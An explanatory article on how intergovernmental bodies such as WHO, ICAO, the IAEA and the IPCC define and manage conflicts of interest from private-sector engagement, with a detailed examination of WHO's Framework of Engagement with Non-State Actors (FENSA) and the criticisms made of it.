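# Conflict-of-interest rules for private-sector engagement in intergovernmental bodies

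## What a conflict of interest is, and how companies reach intergovernmental bodies

An intergovernmental body is an organization or treaty conference in which states are the members and make the decisions. These bodies write rules on tobacco, aircraft and the transport of radioactive material, and companies gain or lose money depending on the wording. Those companies also employ many of the people who know the subject best. A body would probably write worse rules without any industry engineers, but it would do little regulating if it let industry write the rules alone. Conflict-of-interest rules exist to manage this dependence on industry expertise. They vary widely between bodies, partly because the bodies work differently and partly because they disagree about what a conflict of interest is.

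### From proposal to rule

Intergovernmental bodies divide their work in broadly similar ways. Member states make the decisions. A secretariat, the permanent staff who owe loyalty to the body and not to their home governments, prepares the work. Expert committees draft or review the text. Observers attend meetings, and often speak and submit papers, but cannot vote.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Delegations from all its member states meet in the World Health Assembly. According to WHO's *World Health Assembly* page, the Assembly sets the organization's policies, appoints its Director-General and approves its budget.

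The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is a treaty that has been in force since 2005. The states that have joined it make decisions at the treaty's own meeting, the Conference of the Parties (COP). Article 5.3 of the treaty requires these states to protect tobacco-control policy from the tobacco industry's interests.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical rules for international flight. A Council of 36 of its 193 member states adopts the rules. ICAO manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years.

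The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for nuclear power plants, medical radiation, radioactive waste and transport. Madsen explains in *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* that states choose whether to apply them, but the standards apply to the agency's own operations and to the help it gives countries.

At ICAO, a proposal goes through several stages before any state votes on it. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a topic can come from an accident investigation, an ICAO Assembly, a regional body, a single state or industry. The secretariat, the Council and the Air Navigation Commission (a group of 19 technical experts) review the topic before it joins the work programme. A panel or working group, generally made up of specialists from states and industry, then develops a recommendation. The Commission reviews the recommendation, sends it to states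 and industry for comment, revises it and passes it to the Council with an impact assessment and an implementation plan. According to the Polish Civil Aviation Authority, the Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote.

The IAEA secretariat drafts the agency's safety standards. Five committees review each draft, member states comment, and a Commission on Safety Standards endorses it. The agency's Board of Governors then approves the Safety Fundamentals and the Safety Requirements. Madsen mentions no Board approval for the Safety Guides, the lower tier, which recommends how to meet the requirements in practice.

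A company that wants a different rule therefore has little reason to wait for the vote. A tolerance or test method is probably easiest to change while specialists are still arguing over it, and hardest after two years of work and a round of comments.

### Five channels of influence

States choose their own representatives, so a company can influence a rule through a place on a national delegation. Germany sends its federal environment ministry to the IAEA's safety committees, according to *Development of IAEA safety standards*, a page from the German nuclear-safety organization GRS. If another state sent an engineer from its power utility instead, the engineer would speak for that state, and others in the room would see the country's name on the nameplate.

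An observer seat gives less formal power. People from industry attend ICAO's Air Navigation Commission as observers. Observers cannot vote, but they may be able to shape the agenda. *How ICAO works*, by the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), describes how international organizations submit papers to the ICAO Assembly and propose items for the work programme. IFATCA represents a profession, not an industry, but a trade association with the same standing could do the same.

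Experts on drafting committees work on the text itself. The industry specialists in ICAO's working groups are an obvious example. A less visible example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which states commission assessments of climate science. In *Patent-holders on expert committees*, Thorstensen reviewed the panel's writing teams and found patent-holders among them, most of all on infrastructure, industry and transport. He argues that their presence raises the risk of bias.

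Companies can give money to an intergovernmental body or to the people who work for it. Rodwin's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018) quotes an example from an earlier report, in which a company grant pays a professional society to develop a clinical practice guideline. A company gift towards an intergovernmental guideline would raise the same conflict-of-interest question. Smaller sums also matter, and in the disclosure form attached to its conflict-of-interest policy, the IPCC (2024) asks each author to state who pays their travel costs.

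The remaining channel is staff. A company may second (lend) an employee to the secretariat, often while still paying the salary, or it may hire an official afterwards. For example, an official might draft an airworthiness standard while negotiating for a job with an aircraft manufacturer. The OECD (2003), an organization of mostly wealthy states, notes in its guidelines for civil servants that such negotiations are widely considered a conflict of interest. Data on how common these moves are is scarce even at national level, where only nine OECD countries collect it, according to the OECD's *Conflict of interest* page.

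### Primary and secondary interests

The most widely used definition comes from medicine. Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare (*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, *New England Journal of Medicine*). The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, revised this in 2009 to circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence (*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a report edited by Bernard Lo and Marilyn Field). WHO has since written its own definition, which critics dispute.

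The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. For a member of ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, it is aviation as a whole. A state nominates the commissioner and the Council appoints them, but the commissioner must act, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* page, "in the interest of the entire international civil aviation community". A salary, a shareholding, a promotion or a favour to a friend would be a secondary interest. Most secondary interests are respectable, but they become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship. The National Academies committee stated that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests.

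A conflict of interest is a risk that exists whether or not the interest influences the person. People told they have one often take it as an accusation and ask to be judged on their record or their work rather than their finances. The National Academies committee answers that outsiders usually cannot establish a person's motives, and that seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. Judging the work is no easier for people without the expertise, and experts may find a fault only after it has done damage. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. This applies quite strongly to technical standards, where a government official reading the final text is unlikely to be able to tell which of several defensible numbers a company preferred.

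Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The committee judges the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion over the decision. It judges the potential harm by the importance of the primary interest, how far the consequences spread, and how accountable the person is. Even small sums can be a concern, because research suggests that minor gifts can influence decisions without the recipient noticing. A global rule has widespread consequences almost by definition, so an intergovernmental body has reason to be stricter than a university department about the same consulting fee.

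Rodwin, a law professor, thinks the medical definition was a step backwards. The law already had a settled meaning, which grew out of the rules for trustees and others who hold power on someone else's behalf. Under that meaning, a person has a conflict of interest when they are obliged to serve a party or perform a role, and have incentives or divided loyalties that encourage them to breach that obligation. Rodwin worries that a loose phrase like "secondary interest" covers every source of bias, including strong opinions, and so weakens the effort against financial conflicts. His definition has another advantage for intergovernmental bodies because it explicitly includes divided loyalties. Many people in their meetings owe loyalty to two parties, which can happen without any private payment.

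### Lobbyists and committee members

Rodwin also distinguishes a conflict of interest from conflicting interests, which arise when two parties want different things. A lobbyist for an aircraft manufacturer who asks ICAO for a looser noise limit may be wrong about noise, but has no conflict of interest, because the lobbyist's job is to argue for the manufacturer. A colleague from the same firm does have one when serving on a committee that must recommend the limit in the interest of all aviation. Both are paid by the manufacturer, but the committee member has a second duty, and the salary may influence how they carry it out.

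A company can have a great deal of influence without anyone having a conflict of interest. An observer who openly speaks for an industry association, like a lobbyist, has no conflict. If such observers crowd out everyone else, the body has a problem of access and balance. Disclosure forms will not help, since everybody already knows whom the observers work for. Disclosure forms and recusal (withdrawal from a discussion or decision because of a conflict) are for people who owe the body their own judgement.

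### Actual, apparent and potential conflicts

The OECD distinguishes between actual, apparent and potential conflicts of interest. In an actual conflict, an official has private interests that could improperly influence their work. In an apparent conflict, the official's private interests seem able to do so but in fact are not. A potential conflict is one that would arise if the official later took on certain duties. For example, an IAEA staff member who works on recruitment and owns shares in a reactor builder has a potential conflict, which would become actual if she moved to the team that drafts reactor standards. If a private interest has already compromised an official's work, the OECD describes this as misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

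The National Academies committee dislikes the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts because, in its view, it suggests that nothing real has happened until somebody puts the private interest first. This objection does not apply to the OECD, which considers a conflict actual if improper influence is merely possible. It does apply to some UN practice. The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Mechanisms and Policies Addressing Conflict of Interest* (2017) reports that UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, called a conflict "actual" when private interests interfere with official duties.

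The committee also fears that rules about appearances invite accusations from people who know little about the facts, which is a fair worry about the OECD's concept of apparent conflicts. But appearances have practical consequences in intergovernmental bodies that they may not have in a hospital. States apply the IAEA's safety standards at their own discretion, so a government that suspects a manufacturer wrote a standard can decline to apply it.

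Policies use different terms, which matters when comparing them. The IPCC uses "potential conflict" for circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question someone's objectivity, which is closer to what the OECD calls an "apparent conflict". The IPCC counts an author's pending application for a particular job, but excludes future interests, such as the chance that an author might one day apply, as too speculative.

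### Individual and institutional conflicts

An organization can also have a conflict of interest. Rodwin says an institutional conflict exists when an organization performs two or more roles that work against each other, typically because its finances conflict with its mission. His example is an institution that evaluates a medicine while earning income from its sales. The conflict would exist even if the institution's staff owned no shares and took no gifts. An organization's mandate can also create a conflict. An agency that must both promote a technology and make it safe may find that success at one duty looks like failure at the other.

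Writers disagree about the boundary between individual and institutional conflicts. The Institute of Medicine's report counts senior officials' personal holdings as institutional conflicts when those officials act for the organization. Rodwin replies that these are individual conflicts and need no new category. His version is tidier, and it keeps attention on the institutional conflicts that remain even when every official has honestly disclosed their personal interests.

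Many UN bodies had no definition of an institutional conflict of interest when the UN Joint Inspection Unit compared them in 2017. Its table lists definitions of individual conflicts of interest, but not institutional ones, for ICAO and the IAEA. The International Maritime Organization, which sets shipping rules, had defined both.

### Four test cases

A salaried company engineer on a drafting committee has a conflict of interest under every definition above if the engineer owes the committee independent judgement. The conflict is severe because the salary may be the engineer's whole income and the relationship is long and close, though review by colleagues on the committee reduces the risk somewhat. Whether the engineer should leave is a separate question. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026), which covers the expert panels of a worldwide network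 of science academies, directs academies to check whether a candidate holds a position in an organization that may profit from the panel's conclusions. It also recognizes that someone in such a position may have knowledge the panel badly needs, and it leaves the decision to be made case by case. The IPCC is stricter and lets an author with an unresolved conflict stay only in exceptional circumstances, where the contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable. It then publishes the conflict and its reasons for letting the author stay.

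It is harder to say whether an academic has a conflict when a company funds their laboratory. The academic isn't paid personally, and the National Academies committee is generally less concerned about properly overseen payments to an institution than about a personal consulting fee. Yet long-term funding has more potential for influence than a single grant, and an academic whose laboratory would close without the company has a strong reason to keep it content. The IPCC requires authors to disclose significant and relevant research support, and its form covers grants, equipment, assistants and paid travel. It judges separately whether that support is a conflict, a term it reserves for cases where someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. Under the broader medical definition, the academic has a conflict, and its severity depends on how much of the laboratory's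 budget comes from the company.

The definitions give different answers for a civil servant whose state owns the company. The OECD counts only interests that an official holds in a private capacity, so under its guidelines a civil servant with no shares and no promised job has no conflict. That seems right for a national delegate, whose task is to represent the state, including its financial interests. It seems wrong when the same person joins an expert committee in a personal capacity and no longer speaks for the state. The civil servant then has two duties, which fits Rodwin's category of divided loyalty. The National Academies committee might call this a conflict of obligation, its term for a clash between two duties that each have a claim to priority. Rules limited to private financial interests do not cover it. As owner of a company and regulator of its industry, the state also has an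 institutional conflict, which the civil servant cannot resolve by filing a declaration.

The last case is an expert with a strong published opinion and no money at stake. The IPCC treats this as bias, not a conflict of interest, and deals with it by putting people with different views on the same team. Rodwin agrees with the distinction. The medical definition is less clear, since its secondary interests include recognition for personal achievement, and an expert gains some recognition when a committee adopts his or her theory. But nearly every specialist worth appointing has a reputation tied to some view, and disqualifying them for it would also give companies an easy way to challenge their critics. The InterAcademy Partnership considers bias too subjective to judge and leaves it out of the statement that panel members sign, but it does ask the nominating academies whether a candidate's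 past positions cast doubt on his or her respect for other views.

### The kinds of safeguard

Intergovernmental bodies draw on seven kinds of safeguard, often several at once:

- Exclude: keep an industry away from the making of policy, the approach behind Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty.
- Screen: carry out due diligence, a check of who an outside party is, who funds it and what it wants, before dealing with it.
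- Disclose: have experts and officials list jobs, payments, holdings and ties on a declaration of interests.
- Recuse: have a person with a conflict withdraw from the discussion or the decision.
- Separate functions: give tasks that pull against each other, such as promoting a technology and regulating it, to different people or bodies.
- Restrict money: refuse or limit company funds, above all for normative work, the writing of standards and guidelines.
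- Restrict job moves: limit secondments, and set a cooling-off period before a person may move between a regulated firm and the body that sets its rules.

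## Screening every engagement: the WHO framework for non-state actors

WHO relies mainly on screening. Its staff must check a company before they accept its money, use its data or speak at its conference. The rules are in the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA), which WHO's member states adopted in 2016. "Non-state actor" is WHO's term for NGOs, private-sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. FENSA also contains some bans and some limits on company money, but these are narrow, so WHO staff decide most cases on their merits.

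### From a forum to a framework

FENSA began as a plan for a forum where companies, civil society and academics would join states in helping to shape WHO's agenda. WHO's secretariat proposed the forum when the organization started a reform programme in 2011. The secretariat later dropped the forum and began to write rules for dealing with outsiders, according to *Reform and WHO*, a 2015 article by Gopakumar of the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries.

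WHO's existing rules had large gaps. The NGO rules covered only "official relations", a status that lets an organization attend WHO's governing meetings. Separate guidelines covered companies, but the Executive Board, the smaller body that meets between Assemblies, had only noted them. Gopakumar counted 202 NGOs in official relations and objected that many were really business associations, had companies on their governing bodies or took company money. In one of his examples, many members of the WHO committee behind a 2009 guideline on biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) had also served on an expert panel of the International Conference on Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements. Gopakumar says they brought that body's norms into the guideline, which critics said kept competitors out of the market.

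States agreed that WHO should work with outsiders, but they disagreed about how far to protect it from them. *Framework of engagement with non-State actors*, by the People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, reports that states asked for stronger protection against private-sector conflicts of interest at the World Health Assembly in May 2014. By 2015, according to Gopakumar, most developing countries wanted firm barriers, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States pressed for more engagement with companies and fewer restrictions. At that year's Assembly, states negotiated for seven days without settling the rules on conflicts of interest, secondments or industries other than tobacco and arms.

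Companies lobbied during the talks. Seitz (2016), in *FENSA*, a briefing for the Global Policy Forum, reports that the United States Council for International Business claimed credit for the delay in 2015. She also describes a leaked email in which a food-industry organization whose members include Coca-Cola and Nestlé claimed that a group of mostly Western governments held a position "essentially equivalent to ours". Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence, but the final text did leave the food industry off the list of banned industries.

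In October 2015 the secretariat also warned states that WHO entered into tens of thousands of engagements a year, and that fully screening each one could overload the system. It estimated that a public register would cost $734,000 to start, which is small beside a two-year budget of about $4.4 billion. Staff time was the larger worry, which probably explains why the final framework allows a shorter procedure for low-risk cases. The European Union feared that the rules would slow WHO down in emergencies. The Assembly still adopted the framework on 28 May 2016, as resolution WHA69.10.

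### Who counts as a company

WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) divides all outside organizations into four groups: NGOs, private-sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. General rules apply to all four, and each group also has its own policy. The private sector includes businesses, the associations that represent them, state-owned companies that act like private ones, and any body that is not "at arm's length" from its commercial sponsors.

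The arm's-length test matters because a company can fund a patient group or set one up. WHO must decide whether companies have so much influence over an NGO, foundation or university, through money or a role in its decisions, that it should count as a private-sector entity. If the organization still makes its own decisions, WHO can leave it in its original group but "may apply" some of the company rules, such as the ban on paying for normative work. An NGO that gets half its income from drug makers could therefore face all, some or none of the company rules, depending on how WHO staff judge its independence.

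FENSA covers five types of interaction, with these main rules for companies:

| Interaction | What a company may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Attend WHO consultations, hearings and other meetings | No part in any decision |
| Resources | Give money, goods or free services | Not for normative work, and generally not for a project in which the company has a direct commercial interest |
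| Evidence | Supply data and technical knowledge | WHO analyses the material independently and should publish it where possible |
| Advocacy | Promote WHO's standards | The company must commit to implementing those standards in full |
| Technical collaboration | Help with product development, training or emergencies | The work must serve WHO's interest and must not influence its standards |

According to WHO's internal manual, FENSA doesn't cover purchases, the assessment of individual products, or experts who act in an individual capacity, for whom WHO has separate disclosure forms. It also doesn't cover the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the body through which WHO and the UN's food agency set food standards. Seitz says the United States asked for the Codex exemption. Codex has its own rules of procedure, but FENSA doesn't govern it even though its decisions matter a great deal to food companies.

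### From proposal to decision

A proposal starts in the technical unit that wants to work with the outside party. Under WHO's manual, the unit first checks that the engagement would be in WHO's interest and fit its programme of work. The unit then asks the outside party for its founding document and the names of its governing body members, funders, and parent or subsidiary organizations. The party must also sign a statement about ties to the tobacco and arms industries. The unit writes a concept note covering the purpose, the budget and each side's role, and sends everything to a FENSA focal point, a staff member who handles these cases for that part of WHO.

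The focal point carries out a simplified review. If the risk looks high, for example because the proposal involves standard-setting or raises a conflict of interest, the focal point may refer the proposal to a specialized team, the Due Diligence and Non-State Actors Unit. PAHO (2023), WHO's office for the Americas, reports that its staff always carry out the standard review when a proposal involves a contribution, standard-setting, the private sector or an organization whose activities harm health.

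Due diligence and risk assessment are separate checks. Due diligence concerns the outside party. Staff compare what the party has told them with media reports, company profiles, legal records and government sources, and decide which of the four groups it belongs to. Risk assessment concerns the particular engagement. The same company might pose a small risk when it donates tents after an earthquake but a serious one when it comments on a treatment guideline. WHO lists seven risks for staff to consider, including undue influence on standards, implied endorsement of a product, an unfair advantage over competitors and the "whitewashing" of the party's image. Staff should go ahead only if the benefits to public health outweigh the risks that remain.

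The specialized team makes a recommendation, and the manager of the technical unit makes the final decision. The manager can accept the proposal, accept it with safeguards, refuse it or end an existing engagement. Difficult cases can go to a Proposal Review Committee, which a deputy director-general chaired in 2018, but it too only makes recommendations.

The weakest point in the procedure is probably that the manager who decides usually runs the project that would receive the money or the data, and may have spent months talking to the company. The manager knows the work best, and a central committee could hardly rule on tens of thousands of proposals a year. But it could rule on the small share that involve both a company and a standard.

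Once WHO accepts an engagement, it publishes a summary of the party's information in an online register. The party is responsible for the accuracy of its entry and must update it every year. Member states can see more than the public can, including a summary of the due diligence and, on request, the full report. The Director-General reports on the framework to the Executive Board each year. WHO can warn a party that gives false information or attempts undue influence, or end the engagement, and it must return any money later found to violate the rules.

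In an emergency, the Director-General may relax these procedures but must tell member states without undue delay and justify the decision in the next annual report. Gopakumar (2023) says in *WHO* that member states had received no such notice by February 2023, three years into the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Bans and limits

FENSA bars WHO from engaging with the arms industry, the tobacco industry, or anyone who works to further the tobacco industry's interests. The tobacco ban matches WHO's tobacco treaty, which treats the industry's interests as irreconcilable with public health, but it has been hard to apply in borderline cases. WHO's *Engagement with non-State actors* (2018), an annual report to the Board, states that staff struggled to define consistently what "furthering the interests" of tobacco means. For example, a packaging firm with one cigarette maker among its customers might be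 excluded under a broad definition but not under a narrow one.

For other industries that harm health, the rule is only that WHO "will exercise particular caution". This applies to organizations whose activities harm health and conflict with WHO's policies, particularly those on noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes. Negotiators had discussed naming alcohol, food and drink, and breast-milk substitutes, but the clause names no industry because developed countries opposed it, according to Gopakumar's 2015 article. In 2013, Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, had warned that "Big Food, Big Soda, and Big Alcohol" used the same tactics as the tobacco industry. Under the clause, staff must scrutinize a brewer more closely than a software company, but WHO can still engage with the brewer.

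WHO does not accept company contributions for normative work, and its definition of standard-setting includes gathering information and preparing a text as well as deciding on it. It refuses money from a company with a direct commercial interest in the project, with exceptions for clinical trials and product development. If the interest is only indirect, staff may accept the money with caution and should invite other companies in the same position to contribute too. No programme may come to depend on company money. Companies may help to pay for a WHO meeting as a whole, but not for particular guests' travel or the reception.

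WHO accepts secondments from NGOs, foundations and academic institutions, but not from companies. When the Assembly adopted FENSA, it asked for criteria that would limit secondments to two years, keep them out of managerial and sensitive posts, and require public announcement of the positions. Earlier practice was looser. Seitz counts 37 secondments from non-state actors between 2012 and 2015, and says that people from the Gates Foundation and the United Nations Foundation had held top management posts. In July 2018 WHO reported only three secondments, two of them from foundations. Both of these secondees worked on polio, and one was a strategist from the United Nations Foundation who supported WHO's outreach to donors.

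The secondment rule may have a gap. WHO's manual also provides for unpaid consultants who stay on a non-state actor's payroll, an arrangement much like a secondment. The specialized team reviews these cases. The manual's FENSA chapter does not exclude consultants paid by companies, although WHO has other conditions for such contracts.

International business associations can enter official relations with WHO, but individual companies cannot. The Executive Board grants this status and reviews it every three years. The association may then send a representative to meetings of WHO's governing bodies, without a vote, and may make statements if the chair agrees. In return, it must follow a three-year plan of joint work, free from concerns "primarily of a commercial or profit-making nature". It is unclear what this excludes when the partner exists to represent companies. Gopakumar cites the Global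 Medical Technology Alliance, whose members represent the makers of 85 percent of the world's medical devices. Under the old rules, it had official relations as an NGO, and its plan with WHO involved training health workers in the safe use of devices, which may be useful but may also help to sell them.

### A device maker and a guideline

Suppose WHO is preparing a guideline on when clinics should use a type of blood-testing device. A company that makes the device offers a grant towards the work and unpublished data from its own trials.

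The technical unit collects the company's documents and writes a concept note. The note should list the grant and the data separately, because different rules apply to them. The focal point sees that the proposal involves both a standard and a company with a stake in the result, so the proposal should go to the specialized team. The team looks for links to tobacco or arms, checks for past lawsuits and identifies parent companies. In this example, it finds nothing troubling.

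The risk assessment is less favourable. The company would profit if the guideline recommended the device. A rival would be at a disadvantage if WHO relied on one maker's data, and buyers might mistake the company's involvement for an endorsement.

WHO must refuse the grant for two independent reasons: the money would pay for normative work, and the company has a direct commercial interest in the outcome. Offering to pay only for the literature review would not change this, because gathering evidence is part of setting a standard.

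WHO may accept the company's data as evidence, but must analyse it independently and should publish it where possible. The company could present its trials and answer questions at a formal hearing, but could not take part in the decision. WHO should invite rival manufacturers to the hearing on the same terms. The manager would therefore probably accept the data with safeguards and refuse the money, and the public register would then show the company's details.

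This outcome is sensible, but the company could still influence the guideline in other ways. FENSA does not require it to submit its unfavourable trials along with its favourable ones, so WHO's independent analysis could start from a biased sample. The company could instead offer to fund the same department's training courses, which might free other money for the guideline. WHO could accept that grant if the health benefit clearly outweighed the risk. A patient group that takes money from the company could offer to fund the guideline, and WHO staff would have to decide whether to apply FENSA's rules for companies to the group. WHO might also invite one of the company's scientists to advise in an individual capacity, in which case the rules on declarations of interests would apply instead of FENSA.

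### The disputed definition

WHO's definition of a conflict of interest follows the one used in medicine and adds cases where a secondary interest "may be reasonably perceived to unduly influence" someone's judgement or actions. WHO describes the secondary interest as "a vested interest in the outcome of WHO's work in a given area" and the primary interest as "WHO's work".

WHO's definition of an institutional conflict of interest has drawn more criticism. It describes a situation in which "the conflicting interest of a non-State actor" may unduly influence WHO's own primary interest, so the secondary interest belongs to the outside party. In Rodwin's terms, a drug company that wants a favourable guideline and an agency that wants an accurate one have conflicting interests. WHO would itself have a conflict of interest if it needed the company's money while judging the company's product.

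PHM's *Engagement with NSAs* quotes Rodwin's 2020 account of civil-society groups' objections to FENSA. One objection was that FENSA does not use the standard definition of conflict of interest found in law and dictionaries, which confuses the analysis and weakens the response. Gopakumar had made a similar complaint about the draft in 2015. He argued that an institutional conflict arises when a staff member or expert leads WHO into an engagement that puts an outsider's interest above public health. In Rodwin's scheme, that is closer to an individual conflict, so the critics agree that WHO's definition is unusual but not on what should replace it.

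If the conflict lies in the outsider's interests, it makes sense to investigate the outsider, as FENSA does at length. WHO would also have to examine its own budget if the conflict lay in its own incentives, and it would hesitate to let the manager whose project needs the grant make the final decision. FENSA does contain rules that address WHO's incentives, such as the ban on company money for normative work, but its definition of a conflict of interest doesn't explain why they are there.

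Critics also suspect that WHO never wanted a strict definition. Gopakumar cites the public-health researcher Judith Richter's account that in 2001 WHO commissioned a report on assessing conflicts of interest, briefly showed it to staff and then withdrew it. WHO gave no official reason, though two senior staff members had reportedly objected. The account is second-hand and the episode predates FENSA by fifteen years, so it is weak evidence about the present framework. But Gopakumar wrote in 2023 that WHO still had no public policy on institutional conflicts of interest, and that insiders said none existed.

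In January 2024, the Executive Board considered an application for official relations from the Center for Reproductive Rights, a legal advocacy group. The secretariat had found that the group met the criteria. According to WHO's *Provisional summary record of the thirteenth meeting* (2024), many states from Africa and the Middle East objected to the group's views on sexual and reproductive rights. Egypt spoke of the risk of conflicts of interest, and Malaysia cited the FENSA principle that protects WHO's integrity and reputation. Nobody had suggested that the group would make money from WHO's decisions. The dispute illustrates Rodwin's fear that a broad definition lets states treat an unwelcome opinion as a conflict of interest.

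### Equal footing or a single set of rules

The other main objection is to the term "non-state actor" itself. Rodwin reports the criticism that the term puts businesses and public-interest groups on an equal footing and legitimizes companies' participation in health policy. In a statement to the Executive Board, made also on behalf of PHM, Medicus Mundi International called the draft framework a "Trojan horse" for private interests. Jeffery adds, in *WHO Framework of engagement with non-State actors (FENSA)*, that earlier policy had largely kept business groups out of WHO's governance, while FENSA expressly lets them in.

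Defenders answer that a single framework closes loopholes. Under the old system, a trade association could enter official relations by calling itself an NGO, and most other contacts with NGOs had no rules. FENSA classifies trade associations as private-sector entities and applies the same rules to them as to companies. Seitz calls FENSA the first comprehensive framework of its kind in the UN system. WHO's own initial evaluation praised it as more coherent and integrated than the separate policies it replaced, and as a precedent for other UN bodies. Governments have defended it too. Australia told the Board in 2024 that FENSA gives member states more insight into who is dealing with WHO and saves them from debating each admission.

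Each side is right about a different part of the framework. The rules on participation and evidence are almost word for word the same for companies as for NGOs, so critics are right that the two are on an equal footing there. The rules on resources differ sharply. NGOs may second staff to WHO, receive grants from it and contribute to normative work, but companies may do none of these. WHO may also cosponsor an NGO's meetings but not a company's.

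Jeffery also objects that FENSA encourages staff to spread contributions among competing companies when those companies have an indirect interest. This objection is harder to answer. He points out that WHO's own technical consultation on nutrition rejected this reasoning in 2015, because one party's conflict does not cancel out another's. Soft-drink makers may compete for customers and still all want a weak guideline on sugar. Spreading contributions among them prevents favouritism towards one company, but it doesn't protect WHO from the industry as a whole.

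### What is known about how it works

The main official assessment is the initial evaluation, which the Assembly requested for 2019 and the Executive Board received in 2020. In its invitation to contribute, which the campaign group Baby Milk Action published, WHO said the evaluation would assess how the organization had implemented FENSA and what effect it had on WHO's work, "not the Framework itself". The evaluators consulted organizations in official relations and also reported staff views.

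The evaluators, as PHM quotes them, described implementation as "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic". Staff felt that senior management had not supported the framework at first, and WHO had no organization-wide plan for implementing it and too little money to do so. Some staff thought that rules and resolutions were paralysing WHO. The evaluators recommended better communication, easier access to expert advice, an engagement strategy and a system for monitoring engagements. Most of these findings and recommendations concern administration. The evaluation is good evidence that WHO applied the screening unevenly in the first years, but it cannot establish whether the screening kept companies from influencing a guideline.

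WHO publishes little information about how many proposed engagements it refuses. Its 2018 annual report refers to "thousands of engagements regularly entered into" but does not give the number of proposals staff rejected. PAHO mentions "hundreds of simplified reviews" of low-risk engagements. The public register lists only parties that WHO has accepted, so companies it turned away do not appear. Even an accurate count would need careful interpretation, because a low refusal rate could mean that staff approve proposals with little scrutiny, that unsuitable companies don't apply, or that units drop bad ideas before anyone writes a concept note.

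The 2018 report is more useful on the problems staff encountered. WHO wanted to cosponsor large health events to promote its goals, but companies with a commercial interest in the events were often cosponsors too. FENSA forbids WHO to cosponsor an event alongside a health-related company, and the secretariat said it was reviewing its practice. Two years after FENSA's adoption, staff also still found it hard to decide how much outsiders should contribute to normative work. WHO needs their data but must avoid their influence, since independence matters most in this work.

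Critics have looked at individual cases. Gopakumar's 2023 article concentrates on WHO's partnership with FIFA, the world football federation, which began in 2019. The partners promoted physical activity and tobacco-free stadiums, and the Director-General told the Board that the campaign around the 2022 World Cup had reached billions of people. Coca-Cola was one of FIFA's commercial partners, while Budweiser and McDonald's sponsored the tournament. Gopakumar argues that the partnership improved the image of these companies and of FIFA, which had faced criminal investigations for corruption. Staff may have decided that reaching such a large audience justified this risk, as FENSA allows, but the public cannot check because only member states can see the risk assessments.

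He also claims that the secretariat had never reclassified an NGO as a private-sector entity, and that many NGOs with substantial company funding still took part as NGOs. If this is right, reclassification, one of the framework's most important protections, had gone unused for almost seven years. He is a committed opponent of WHO's approach, and the claim is difficult to verify from outside. WHO's manual requires staff to sort every party into a group, but sorting a new applicant is easier than telling a long-standing partner that it now counts as a private-sector entity.

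Another complaint concerns the burden of screening. The African states told the Board in 2024 that FENSA had helped bring in money for health emergencies but had also increased their region's workload, and they asked for dedicated resources. If reviews take too long for a project's schedule, managers have a reason to describe proposals as low-risk.

### Money from elsewhere

Companies provide only a small part of WHO's income directly. According to Gopakumar, the private sector gave $25 million in 2012, while philanthropic foundations gave $310 million. Seitz puts companies at around 2 percent of voluntary contributions in 2014–2015, and foundations at 13 percent. Most voluntary money is earmarked for purposes agreed with the donor, including the Gates Foundation's entire 2014 contribution of about $256 million.

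FENSA restricts foundations much less than companies. A philanthropic foundation must be clearly independent of companies in its governance and decisions, and its gifts must not create a conflict of interest, but FENSA does not ban it from paying for normative work. Even a foundation with no product to sell may have strong views about which diseases and treatments deserve attention, and its earmarked grants can influence which guidelines WHO has the staff to write.

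The WHO Foundation is a legally separate body set up in Switzerland in 2020 to raise money for WHO's work from companies, wealthy individuals and the public. If the device maker from the example gave its grant to the WHO Foundation, WHO would not be a party to that gift. WHO would apply FENSA when the foundation passed the money on, and the donor would then be a philanthropic foundation, which is not automatically banned from funding normative work.

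WHO could still stop the grant. Its due diligence covers a donor's sources of funding, and staff may apply the rules for companies to a foundation that companies influence. For this to work, WHO would have to receive the company's name and any conditions on the gift along with the money, and the WHO Foundation would have to screen its donors about as strictly as WHO does. A binding rule that treats money according to its original source would be simpler and would not depend on staff noticing the problem.

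### The Executive Board in February 2026

The framework was on the Executive Board's agenda again in February 2026. *WHO Executive Board Strengthens Global Action on Mental Health and NCDs* (2026), an account by the suicide-prevention association IASP, reports that the Board renewed official relations with a wide range of organizations, including IASP for another three years. Member states praised the contribution of non-state actors and noted the need for transparent safeguards.

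WHO's page on non-state actors lists the Board's 2026 documents alongside the criteria for secondments from NGOs, foundations and academic institutions. The secretariat wrote the criteria for the 2017 Assembly, in response to a request in the resolution that adopted FENSA.

In its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026), the NCD Alliance, a network of groups that work on noncommunicable diseases, welcomes the progress on due diligence but expresses concern about a growing number of proposals that involve companies. It asks WHO to report more openly on its private-sector engagements. It also asks member states to extend the outright ban on engagement with the tobacco industry to the alcohol, unhealthy food and drink, breast-milk substitute and fossil-fuel industries, which WHO now approaches with caution case by case.

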